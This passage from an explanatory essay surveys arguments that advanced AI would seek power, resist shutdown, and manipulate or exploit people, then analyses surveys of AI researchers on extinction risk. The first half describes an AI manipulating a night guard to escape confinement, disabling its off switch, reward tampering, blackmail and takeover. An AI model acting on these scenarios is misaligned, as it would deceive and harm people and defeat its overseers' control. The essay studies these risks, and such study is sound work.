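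The talk also defines exploitation, but with the AI system as the possible victim. Omohundro counted a system as exploited if it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return. His example is somebody who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. A travel agent who charges this person $50 per move can send them through all three cities and back to where they started for $150, then begin again. Omohundro concluded that a self-improving system would remove such inconsistencies from itself before anybody could profit from them. He did not say that it could profit from the same inconsistencies in people, who cannot rewrite themselves, though that follows easily enough.

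In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) wrote that if others hold resources, a system will be motivated to get them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". He did not explain when a system would choose one of these over another.

Omohundro had expected his audiences to agree that this was a problem and start working on safe designs. Instead, he recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), some people stood up in his lectures, red in the face and screaming. He added that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the idea. This is his own recollection, but it is consistent with the scepticism of the panel that met at Asilomar in 2009.

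Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the argument its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which split it into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain means would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Even a modest goal can lead to unlimited acquisition. A machine told to make exactly 32 paper clips could go on gathering resources to keep checking that it had made 32, as long as doing so didn't set back any other goal it had.

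Minsky had already imagined a similar case, in which a program used up the Earth's resources to build more computers to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

Bostrom mentions people mainly in a footnote, where he writes that they "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at a small non-profit he had co-founded and held no academic post, had made the point about resources in a 2008 book chapter, writing that an AI could have other uses for people's atoms without hating people. In both versions people are obstacles or raw material, so the argument is about extinction rather than exploitation.

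Bostrom added several qualifications that people who cite him often omit. A system with no easy way to expand might not find extra resources worth the effort. Rivals of similar strength would complicate its reasons for acting in ways he said nobody yet understood. Knowing that an agent has a reason to seek resources is not enough to predict what it will do. He allowed that cooperating with people might be its best course, but thought it would stop as soon as its situation changed enough.

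Richard Loosemore of Wells College argued in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) that this whole family of scenarios is incoherent. He considered a machine that is programmed to make people happy and decides to put everybody on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure, though its programmers protest that this isn't what they meant. Loosemore argued that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would know that its own reasoning could go wrong, and would treat the protest as evidence that it had. He also thought Omohundro, Yudkowsky and others had one kind of design in mind, with explicit goal statements and a number for how good each state of the world is. Human minds seem to work differently, by satisfying many weak constraints at once, and he pointed out that the only working examples, about seven billion of them, were of this second design.

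This is a good objection to the claim that *any* advanced design would have the drives. It is less effective against the chess robot example, because the robot doesn't misunderstand anybody. It could know that its makers would be horrified and still have no reason, given its goal, to care. Loosemore's seven billion examples include swindlers, who understand very well what their victims want. The disagreement is therefore about whether training that teaches a system to understand people's intentions would also make it act on them.

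### Theorems about power

Omohundro and Bostrom did not precisely define "most goals". Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and four colleagues did so in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They worked in the standard setting of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. Roughly, they proved that if one choice keeps open all the options that a second choice does and more, possibly after relabelling the states, then the first choice is best under most ways of assigning the rewards.

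A small decision tree shows why. An agent has two choices:

- Accept shutdown, which leads to outcome A.
- Stay switched on, then pick outcome B, C or D.

Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals should think each of the four outcomes equally likely to be its favourite. Staying on leads to three of them, so it is the better choice in three cases out of four. If it led to nine outcomes instead, it would be better in nine cases out of ten.

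The fractions depend on how one counts outcomes. If the agent cares only about whether it is on or off, B, C and D are equivalent to it and the chance falls to one in two. The theorems also concern agents that behave optimally for goals picked without bias, whereas developers train systems towards particular goals and do not always get optimal behaviour. Turner later warned against reading the result as a prediction about trained systems.

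Philosophers raised similar objections. J. Dmitri Gallow argued in 2024 that some instrumental goals are convergent but power is not, and David Thorstad argued that the theorems do little to support fears of catastrophe. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Tarsney tried to establish how much of the idea is true. Tarsney assumed an agent that maximizes expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. The agent's goals are drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome over any other and rules out no set of preferences except complete indifference.

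On this account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and something more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the position widens the range in every direction, the agent is certain to choose it and would accept some risk to get there. Survival usually offers a wider range than destruction, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it.

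Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and the theory often gives no answer for such choices. An example with four possible outcomes illustrates Tarsney's proof of this. In one position, the agent can rule out a single outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of one third each. In the other, it can raise the probability of a single outcome to one half, leaving the rest at one sixth each. The table gives the expected utility of each position for two agents.

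| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the second wants a better chance of the one good outcome. A forecaster can't predict what both will do from a general ranking of positions by power, and would have to know something about each agent's goals.

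The exception is an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every random agent would find that chance attractive, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would require great sacrifices. Tarsney's results therefore apply most to a system strong enough to attempt a takeover, and much less to one that has to operate among many rivals.

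More power for one agent does not always mean less for the others. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings. Problems arise when they want different things and nobody gives way. Tarsney mentions that a superintelligent system might wipe people out or enslave them to make sure they could never threaten it, but the mathematics does not distinguish between these two outcomes.

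### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell wrote in Scientific American in 2016 that people who say we can switch off a dangerous machine talk "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility". He and three other AI researchers at Berkeley, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, then described conditions under which a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

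In the game, a machine is considering an action and doesn't know whether the human wants it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to the human, who then allows the action or switches the machine off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A well-informed human would allow the action if it is worth +10 and stop it if it is worth −20, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. A machine that shares the human's goals will therefore defer, because the human knows whether the action is good and the machine doesn't.

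The result weakens if the human makes mistakes or the machine is less uncertain. In the table, the human chooses wrongly at the rate shown, whether the action is good or bad. The columns differ in the probability the machine assigns to the action being good.

| | 0.6 | 0.95 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best it can do without asking | 0 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Defer, human never errs | 6 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Defer, human errs 10% of the time | 4.6 | 8.45 | 9 |
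| Defer, human errs 50% of the time | −1 | 4.25 | 5 |

The unsure machine should keep deferring to the human until the human errs about 43% of the time. The machine that is 95% sure should stop deferring at an error rate just under 10%. A completely sure machine gains nothing by asking even a perfect human, and loses by asking one who might err.

The last column still applies when the machine is certain but wrong. If a faulty program makes it certain that an action is worth +10 when it is really worth −20, it has a reason to disable the switch. Ryan Carey made this point in a 2018 paper, with examples in which errors in a machine's programmed beliefs about human preferences lead it to ignore a shutdown command.

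The game also assumes that the machine already wants what is good for the human and is only unsure what that is. Omohundro's chess robot has no use for information about what people prefer, so the result gives no protection against it. The machine in the game can't influence what the human chooses, whereas McCarthy's machine with the reward button could.

### Manipulation and trade

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists abilities he called cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence Safety* summarizes the list as covering strategic planning, hacking, designing technology, and social manipulation, which means modelling people psychologically and persuading them. Bostrom thought a system could use social manipulation to recruit human helpers or to talk its keepers into releasing it.

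Even if a system could exploit people, the argument that it would have a motive to do so requires two further premises: people control something the system needs, and influencing them is the easiest way to get it. Suppose a confined system needs its night guard to open a network connection, and it learns from his messages that he is hiding gambling debts from his wife. If it offered him racing tips in return for the connection, it would be exploiting him in the full sense.

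In 2002, Yudkowsky tested how hard it would be for a confined AI to talk its way out. He played the AI in text conversations with people who were sure that nothing could persuade them to release it. In the first two games, both people released it. He has never published the conversations, so nobody else can judge how he persuaded them, or whether it would have worked on someone guarding a real AI.

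People can also notice that they are being manipulated. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) that the more aggressively a system exploits patterns in other people's behaviour, the faster they change that behaviour, so the strategy undermines itself. They also note that AI systems can change within days, while laws and habits take months or years. Adaptation may therefore protect people against a trick that a system has to repeat thousands of times, but it would not help the night guard, whom the system needs to fool only once.

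Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein asked in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) whether humanity and a capable, misaligned AI system could live in peace. In their game, people can attack by switching the system off or retraining it, and the system can attack by trying to disempower people. With invented payoffs for illustration, each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gets more by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than under peace.

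Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue. AI systems and people could then trade repeatedly, and an attack would forfeit the future gains. Suppose trade adds 2 to what each side gets from peace. Keeping the peace with a peaceful opponent now yields 5, which is more than the 4 from attacking. Attacking is still the best response to an attack, so peace is now possible but not guaranteed.

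This works only while a superintelligent system gains more from trade than from a successful attack. If a successful attack were worth 100 to the system, or if people had nothing left to sell, the dilemma would return. The game measures only whether both sides gain, so peaceful trade could still be exploitative, like the sale of water in the desert.

### A numerical case from Thompson's model

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, considers when a system would trade and when it would steal, a question Omohundro's list left open. In his example, a misaligned superintelligence that makes paper clips needs zinc, which people own. If a government can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the system buys the zinc. If the system is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to a rival's territory, so it takes only as much as they will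 tolerate without leaving. People fare worse if the system has no rivals, because they have nowhere to flee.

Thompson uses only symbols, so these numbers are invented. Suppose people can produce 100 tonnes of zinc a year. The superintelligence could take all 100 tonnes in the first year, but people would then stop making zinc they could not keep, and it would get only 20 tonnes a year after that. Or it could tax them 40 tonnes every year, which leaves them enough to make the work worthwhile. It never buys the zinc, because buying would bring a net gain equal to only 10 tonnes a year.

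The choice between the other two options depends on the system's patience, measured by a discount factor, which is the value of a tonne next year relative to a tonne now. With a discount factor of 0.9, the tax is worth 40 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 400 tonnes today and taking everything is worth 100 + (0.9 × 20) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 280, so the system taxes. With a less patient discount factor of 0.5, the tax is worth 80 and taking everything is worth 120, so the system takes everything. The two options are worth the same when the discount factor is (100 − 40) ÷ (100 − 20) = 0.75.

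In this example, people permanently lose 40% of what they make and get nothing in return. Thompson calls the result optimistic, which it is compared with extinction, but the model is still one of the clearest accounts of a superintelligence exploiting people. Thompson extends the logic to slavery, where a patient owner would provide food, education and health care as long as they raised output by more than they cost.

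Even a system with only one chance to take anything might not steal. People could refuse to produce more than they need to live, which would leave little to take, so the system might pay them in advance for zinc. If a completed trade is worth 10 to the system and ignoring people is worth 6, it will pay as long as it values the delayed trade at least 60% as much as an immediate one.

The argument suggests a risk in building AI systems that care only about the short term, which some researchers propose as a safety measure because such systems would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that if such a system became powerful anyway, it would take everything at once.

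The mild conclusion for the system without rivals depends on several assumptions, and changing the numbers shows how much each one matters.

**The system expects to keep its position.** Thompson argues that software would be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But if a new rival has a 30% chance each year of taking the people away, the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.63. The tax is then worth about 108 tonnes and taking everything about 134, so the system takes everything.

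**It cannot easily replace what people produce.** If the system could seize the mines and get 60 tonnes a year from robots, taking everything would beat the tax, however patient the system was. Thompson answers with comparative advantage, which means that even a machine better than people at mining may have more valuable things to do with its time. That is a reason to leave the mining to people only if they produce more than the system could get from the land and energy they use. Few owners still use horses to pull carts, for example, because the work rarely pays for the feed.

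In the model's case without rivals, people can't hurt the system, so it has no reason to kill them as a precaution. The model leaves out the potential threats that Bostrom mentions in a footnote.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper led by Bengio, in effect replies to Thompson, though it does not mention him. The paper accepts that a predator has reason not to hunt its prey to extinction. But it points out that companies are designing AI systems to do the work people do now, and argues that a better comparison is an invasive species, which competes with native species for the same place in the ecosystem rather than living off them. It adds that agreements usually hold because neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, which would no longer be true with a superintelligence. The two papers differ most over whether people would go on producing anything a superintelligence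 wanted, a question that no theorem can settle.

### How machine-learning researchers took the arguments over

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) did a lot to bring these arguments into mainstream AI. Its best-known example makes the same point as Omohundro's chess robot. A robot told to fetch the coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off. Russell's remedy, which builds on the off-switch game, is to design machines that remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave.

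The book's passages on social media describe something close to exploitation. Russell argues that a program rewarded for clicks can do better by changing users than by learning what they like, because people with more extreme views are easier to predict. But the profit goes to the company that runs the program, and the program is nowhere near superintelligent. Russell's discussion of superintelligence is mostly about control.

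Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann restated the argument for modern neural networks in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which partly answers Loosemore's complaint that the theory fits only one kind of design. In their account, human raters reward answers that look good, so a network may learn to exploit the raters' mistakes. It may also acquire goals that reach beyond its training tasks, and then seek power to achieve them. As one way such networks could gain control, they describe assistants that manipulate their users emotionally and give them biased information, while people hand over more and more important decisions.

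*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites Omohundro and Bostrom for the claim that self-preservation serves almost any goal. It then explains how training could produce the wrong goal. In one experiment it describes, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway. The paper also discusses reward tampering, in which a system seizes control of the mechanism that gives it rewards.

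Of these three works, Bengio's paper discusses the use of people at greatest length. Bengio writes that a highly persuasive system could get people to act against their own interests, much as an intelligent adult can with a child. Until robots improve, a rogue system would need people to supply its energy and hardware. It might offer a dictator technological or political advantages in return for help, obtain material for blackmail, or spend a long time winning somebody's trust before using it. These are forms of exploitation and manipulation, but in the paper they happen while the system still depends on people. Much of the discussion is therefore a warning about takeover, because the system has every reason to end that dependence, in the extreme case by eliminating people.

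Trivedi and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, accept that Bostrom's and Omohundro's concern has merit, but think it has drawn attention away from harm that requires neither misalignment nor superintelligence. One of their examples is a finding from economics that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Customers then pay more even though each program does what its owner asked.

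## Surveys that asked AI researchers for probabilities

Finding out how many AI researchers shared these fears requires asking many of them the same question, and only a handful of surveys have asked about AI's worst outcomes.

The oldest of these surveys still cited is a 1972 poll that Michie reported in *Nature*. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. About half of those who answered the question on takeover called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

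This is the best evidence that rank-and-file researchers of the period took the idea of a takeover seriously, but Michie says almost nothing about the method. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it isn't clear whether he ran the poll himself, and that a table in a 1973 paper by Firschein and Coles seems to show the same data. Michie doesn't explain how the 67 were chosen or how many skipped the question on takeover. If only 40 answered it, "about half" would be about 20 people.

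Respondents also answered in words rather than numbers, and "substantial" could mean a 5% risk to one person and a 50% risk to another. Not everyone necessarily considered a takeover bad, as Moravec's cheerful predictions later showed. Most respondents thought success in AI would enrich human intellectual and cultural life. Roughly equal numbers expected human-level AI in 20 years, in 50 years and later than that, so many who saw a substantial risk may have seen it as a problem for later generations.

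### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The best-known survey after Michie's came forty years later, when Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Bostrom sent questions to 549 people in 2012 and 2013. They received 170 replies and published the results as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, a looser definition than later surveys used. Respondents had to assume that such a machine would exist one day and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

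On average, they gave the worst outcome 18%. The figure depends heavily on which of four groups one looks at.

| Group | Asked | Replied | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the 2011 Philosophy and Theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 6% |
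| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 8% |

The two conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 replies, so the overall average mostly reflects their answers. People who travel to a conference on artificial general intelligence usually already believe it is possible and important. The most-cited authors are closest to what most readers would think of as AI researchers, and their mean was a third of the enthusiasts'. But only 29 of them replied, so a few very high or very low answers could move their mean by several points.

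### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, found a better way to choose respondents. For the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), Grace and colleagues write to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, regardless of their views on the far future. They kept the question with five outcomes but defined high-level machine intelligence as outdoing people at every task.

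*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round, the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. The survey covered researchers from six publication venues, up from two. Researchers from the original two venues gave very similar answers to the full sample, so the change probably had little effect on comparisons with earlier years. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), a set of replies to critics, also mentions a 2024 round, whose results were still to come that October.

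The table sets these surveys side by side. A dash means that the surveyors' main report gives no such figure.

| Survey | Sample | Asked | Answered | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | British and American computer scientists in or near AI | – | 67 | Risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines (Michie's paraphrase) | About half said "negligible" | – |
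| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | The four groups above | 549 | 170 (31%) | Chance that high-level machine intelligence, assuming it exists, is "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" for humanity in the long run | – | 18% |
| ESPAI 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | The same, with "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | – |
| ESPAI 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences | About 4,270 | 738 (17%) | As in 2016 | 5% | 14% |
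| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 18,459 | 2,778 (15%) | As in 2016 | 5% | 9% |

The median stayed at 5% in all three rounds of ESPAI, even though ChatGPT came out between the second and third and put AI in the news every day. This is decent evidence that the typical respondent since 2016 saw a small but real chance of disaster. There is no comparable evidence for the 1980s or 1990s.

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. But on a separate question about extinction, the mean barely changed, going from 15.7% to 16.2%. The fall may therefore be due more to how people divide 100% among five outcomes than to researchers becoming less worried.

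### Four wordings, four results

In 2023, nearly all participants answered the question with the five outcomes. The surveyors also gave each participant one of three further questions at random, all about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, assuming it exists, being extremely bad in the long run | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
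| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The wording about human inability to control AI is the closest that any of these surveys came to the idea of AI systems escaping control. It received the highest probability estimates, which is odd because extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction through AI advances of any kind. The broader category also includes other possibilities, such as somebody using an obedient system to design a virus that could cause extinction.

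Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the surveyors assigned the versions at random, and the means differed by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. More likely, mentioning a cause made the disaster easier to imagine, and people tend to give a higher probability to things they can imagine.

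The first two rows look inconsistent. The question that assumed high-level machine intelligence and covered every extremely bad outcome had a mean of 9%, while the question about extinction or disempowerment had a mean of 16.2%. The first mean should be higher, because that question covered more outcomes and the other didn't assume AI would become so capable. Some respondents may consider disempowerment bad but not extremely bad. The format probably matters too, since respondents to the broader question had to divide 100% among five outcomes, and a higher probability for the worst one left less for the other four.

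The 100-year limit lowered the mean by less than two points. Either most people who fear such a catastrophe expect it within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit.

### How a median of 5% fits with a large minority at 10% or more

People quote two figures from the 2023 results. The typical researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, and well over a third of researchers put it at 10% or more. Both figures come from the same answers, although they sound incompatible. An example with 100 invented respondents shows how this is possible.

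| Answer | People giving it | Answer × people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 | 0 |
| 1% | 20 | 20 |
| 5% | 20 | 100 |
| 10% | 28 | 280 |
| 50% | 10 | 500 |

If these 100 answers are ordered from lowest to highest, the 50th and 51st are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The highest 38 are 10% or more. The answers add up to 900%, so the mean is 9%. The group also matches two other figures from Grace and colleagues, who found that about 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and one in ten gave at least 25%.

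The ten most pessimistic people contribute 500 of the 900 points, more than half the mean. If they had all said 100% instead of 50%, the mean would have risen to 14% and the median would not have changed. The mean is therefore a poor guide to the typical respondent, and the median doesn't reflect how alarmed the most pessimistic people are.

Medians have their own weakness, which is that people like round numbers. Suppose 13 of the 20 people who said 5% had said 10% instead. The mean would rise by only 0.65 points, from 9% to 9.65%, but the median would double. The median of 10% for the question about control may owe something to this. In the 2023 survey, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10% to one of the three extinction questions, depending on the version. The highest share must belong to the question about control, because the other two had medians of 5%. An article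 that uses it can truthfully report that half of those asked gave at least a 10% chance, and an article that uses another version can't. (The 2022 version of the control question, which only 162 people answered, later became the source of a much-misquoted statistic.)

### The items closest to exploitation

None of these surveys included a question about how likely an AI system is to exploit people. The closest items are among eleven scenarios that Grace and colleagues added in 2023, when they asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each scenario deserved over the next thirty years.

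Of these respondents, 79% thought that manipulation of large-scale trends in public opinion deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Only false information, such as deepfakes, had a higher share, at 86%. The share was 73% both for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and for dangerous groups using it to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

These large majorities were worried mostly about what people might do with AI. The item on public opinion covers both a political party that uses chatbots to mislead voters and a superintelligence that does the same for its own ends, and respondents didn't have to say which they had in mind. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that respondents also didn't have to say whether they thought the scenario was likely or just disastrous.

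The list also included a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals, which is much closer to the usual claim about superintelligence. It was not among the five scenarios that drew the most concern. Every scenario worried more than 30% of respondents, and the fifth-ranked worried 71%, so the share worried about misaligned goals was between those two figures.

In another question, about 650 respondents judged how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. More than four in five thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Taking action to gain power was the only trait for which the median answer was below an even chance. Omohundro and Bostrom had argued that almost any sufficiently capable agent would seek power or resources. The median answer doesn't necessarily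 conflict with that argument, because the most advanced systems of 2043 may not be capable enough for it to apply.

Grace and colleagues also summarized for respondents Stuart Russell's version of Wiener's point that a machine gives people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of the respondents who read the summary, 54% considered this problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems.

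Many AI researchers evidently think that the safety problem is real and that the public misunderstands it. In the 2023 survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Yet 68% thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and 55% of those asked about people's concerns over future risks from AI attributed them largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

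### The people who did not answer

The surveyors contacted 18,459 people with working e-mail addresses in 2023, and 15% replied. Non-response bias arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't, and in theory it could be very large here. Among those who answered, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%. That share would fall to about 6% if every non-respondent would have given a lower probability, and rise to 91% if every non-respondent would have given at least 10%.

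Neither extreme is plausible, and Grace gives reasons to think the real error is much smaller. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and every participant could claim $50 or a similar reward, which attracted people with no special interest in the topic. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions on extinction. By comparison, a larger survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, mainly about attitudes, had a response rate of 4%.

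Grace also checked whether people who worry about AI had raised the result by being more likely to respond. The survey asked how much thought each person had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and only about 10% chose the highest option, which described the topic as a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%, which is strong evidence that the overall median was not produced by people especially worried about AI.

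It is less useful against the opposite bias, in which people don't respond because they think the subject is silly, since they may still have thought about it a great deal. Grace says a tiny informal poll suggested that around 10% of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions, and considers even that unlikely.

Suppose that, in the invented group of 100, 10% of the non-respondents would have said 0% and the rest would have answered as the respondents did. About 47% of everyone contacted would then be below 5%, so the median would remain 5%. If more than about one in six non-respondents would have said 0%, the median would fall to 1%. The share giving at least 10% would change less and would still be about a third. The safest summary of the 2023 survey is that a large minority of AI researchers saw a considerable risk. The often-quoted figure of 5% for the typical researcher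 depends more on the views of the 85% who did not respond.

Other group differences seem to have had less effect. Women responded at about two-thirds of the usual rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. People whose first degree was from Asia were also less likely to respond. Their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was higher than other people's, so a sample that included them in proportion might have shown slightly more concern.

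### Whether the questions created the worry

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he declined because he thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In his view, asking people for the probability that AI will cause extinction promotes the idea that it might.

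Grace replies that about half the respondents had to consider everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. The dedicated extinction question came at the end. Four wordings also produced medians of 5% or 10%, which suggests to Grace that the result doesn't depend on any one wording.

The first reply deals fairly well with the order of the questions. The second misses part of Dietterich's objection, because all four wordings mention human extinction. If merely mentioning it raises people's estimates, it will raise them in all four, and the answers will still agree with one another.

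There is evidence that people are very suggestible about small probabilities. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of various rare events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than the others did. Someone who says 5% may mean only "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", and might choose a much smaller number after seeing the odds of being struck by lightning.

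AI researchers use probabilities in their work, so they may be harder to sway than the average graduate. Grace and colleagues also found that those who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher numbers, which makes it less likely that a little more reflection would bring everyone down to one in a million. But wording still affects researchers' answers. Those asked when machines could do all *tasks* better and more cheaply than people gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance by 2047. Those asked about all *occupations*, which is almost the same event, gave a date nearly seventy years later, 2116.

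The form of the question also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the year in which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and their answers put the 50% point 17 years away. The other half gave the probability for a given year, and their answers put it 34 years away.

Many respondents probably had no number in mind before the surveyors asked for one, though that doesn't mean they were indifferent to extinction. An exact figure such as 5% therefore says little about how worried they were. It is harder to dismiss the fact that most respondents didn't answer zero or close to it. The answers of the much smaller group who gave 25% or more are also hard to dismiss, since people with only a vague sense that anything is possible don't usually choose a number that high.

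### Skill at forecasting

Grace and colleagues admit that their respondents are experts in AI research but have no known skill at forecasting. Specialists in other fields have often forecast poorly.

The survey's forecasts have not held up well since 2023. Respondents thought it would take 27 years before AI had an even chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. As Live Science reported, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026, less than three years after the survey.

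A more recent panel made the same kind of mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly questions a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The median expert also expected the best AI system to score 14% on a test of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Newer systems soon showed that the programming forecast was much too low, as the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges.

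A single early success doesn't prove a probability wrong, since someone who gives an event an even chance within 27 years should also allow some chance of it happening within three. But the errors were all in cases where progress was faster than the experts expected, and the ESPAI respondents seem to have noticed. Between 2022 and 2023, they moved their date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047.

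Someone who is wrong about how soon a machine will prove theorems may still be right about what it will do to people afterwards. Karger's study, a forecasting tournament held in 2022, is the best available comparison between experts and skilled forecasters on the danger itself. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of argument between the two groups did little to bring their estimates closer.

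Poor forecasting is a serious objection to using these surveys to calculate the risk of extinction, but the surveys can still be evidence of what AI researchers worry about.

### Newer surveys of different people

In February 2026, organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk research, collected estimates from participants. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median probability of a catastrophe from AI was 25%, compared with 5% for most of the ESPAI questions.

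The two years or so between the surveys probably explain little of this difference. The summit brought together people who had chosen to spend their careers preventing such a catastrophe, and few people do that for a risk they consider negligible. Müller and Bostrom found the same pattern when they compared visitors to conferences on artificial general intelligence with the most-cited authors in AI. The 25% fairly describes opinion among leaders in AI safety, but attributing it to "AI researchers" in general is misleading.

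Besides superforecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute's broader panel includes leading AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, so its "median expert" is not the median AI researcher. Most of the published questions concern how fast AI will advance and spread, and the panel's answers to those have been cautious. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which members estimated when AI would outperform excellent professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

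*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagreed a great deal. About half the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty, and a single median shows neither.

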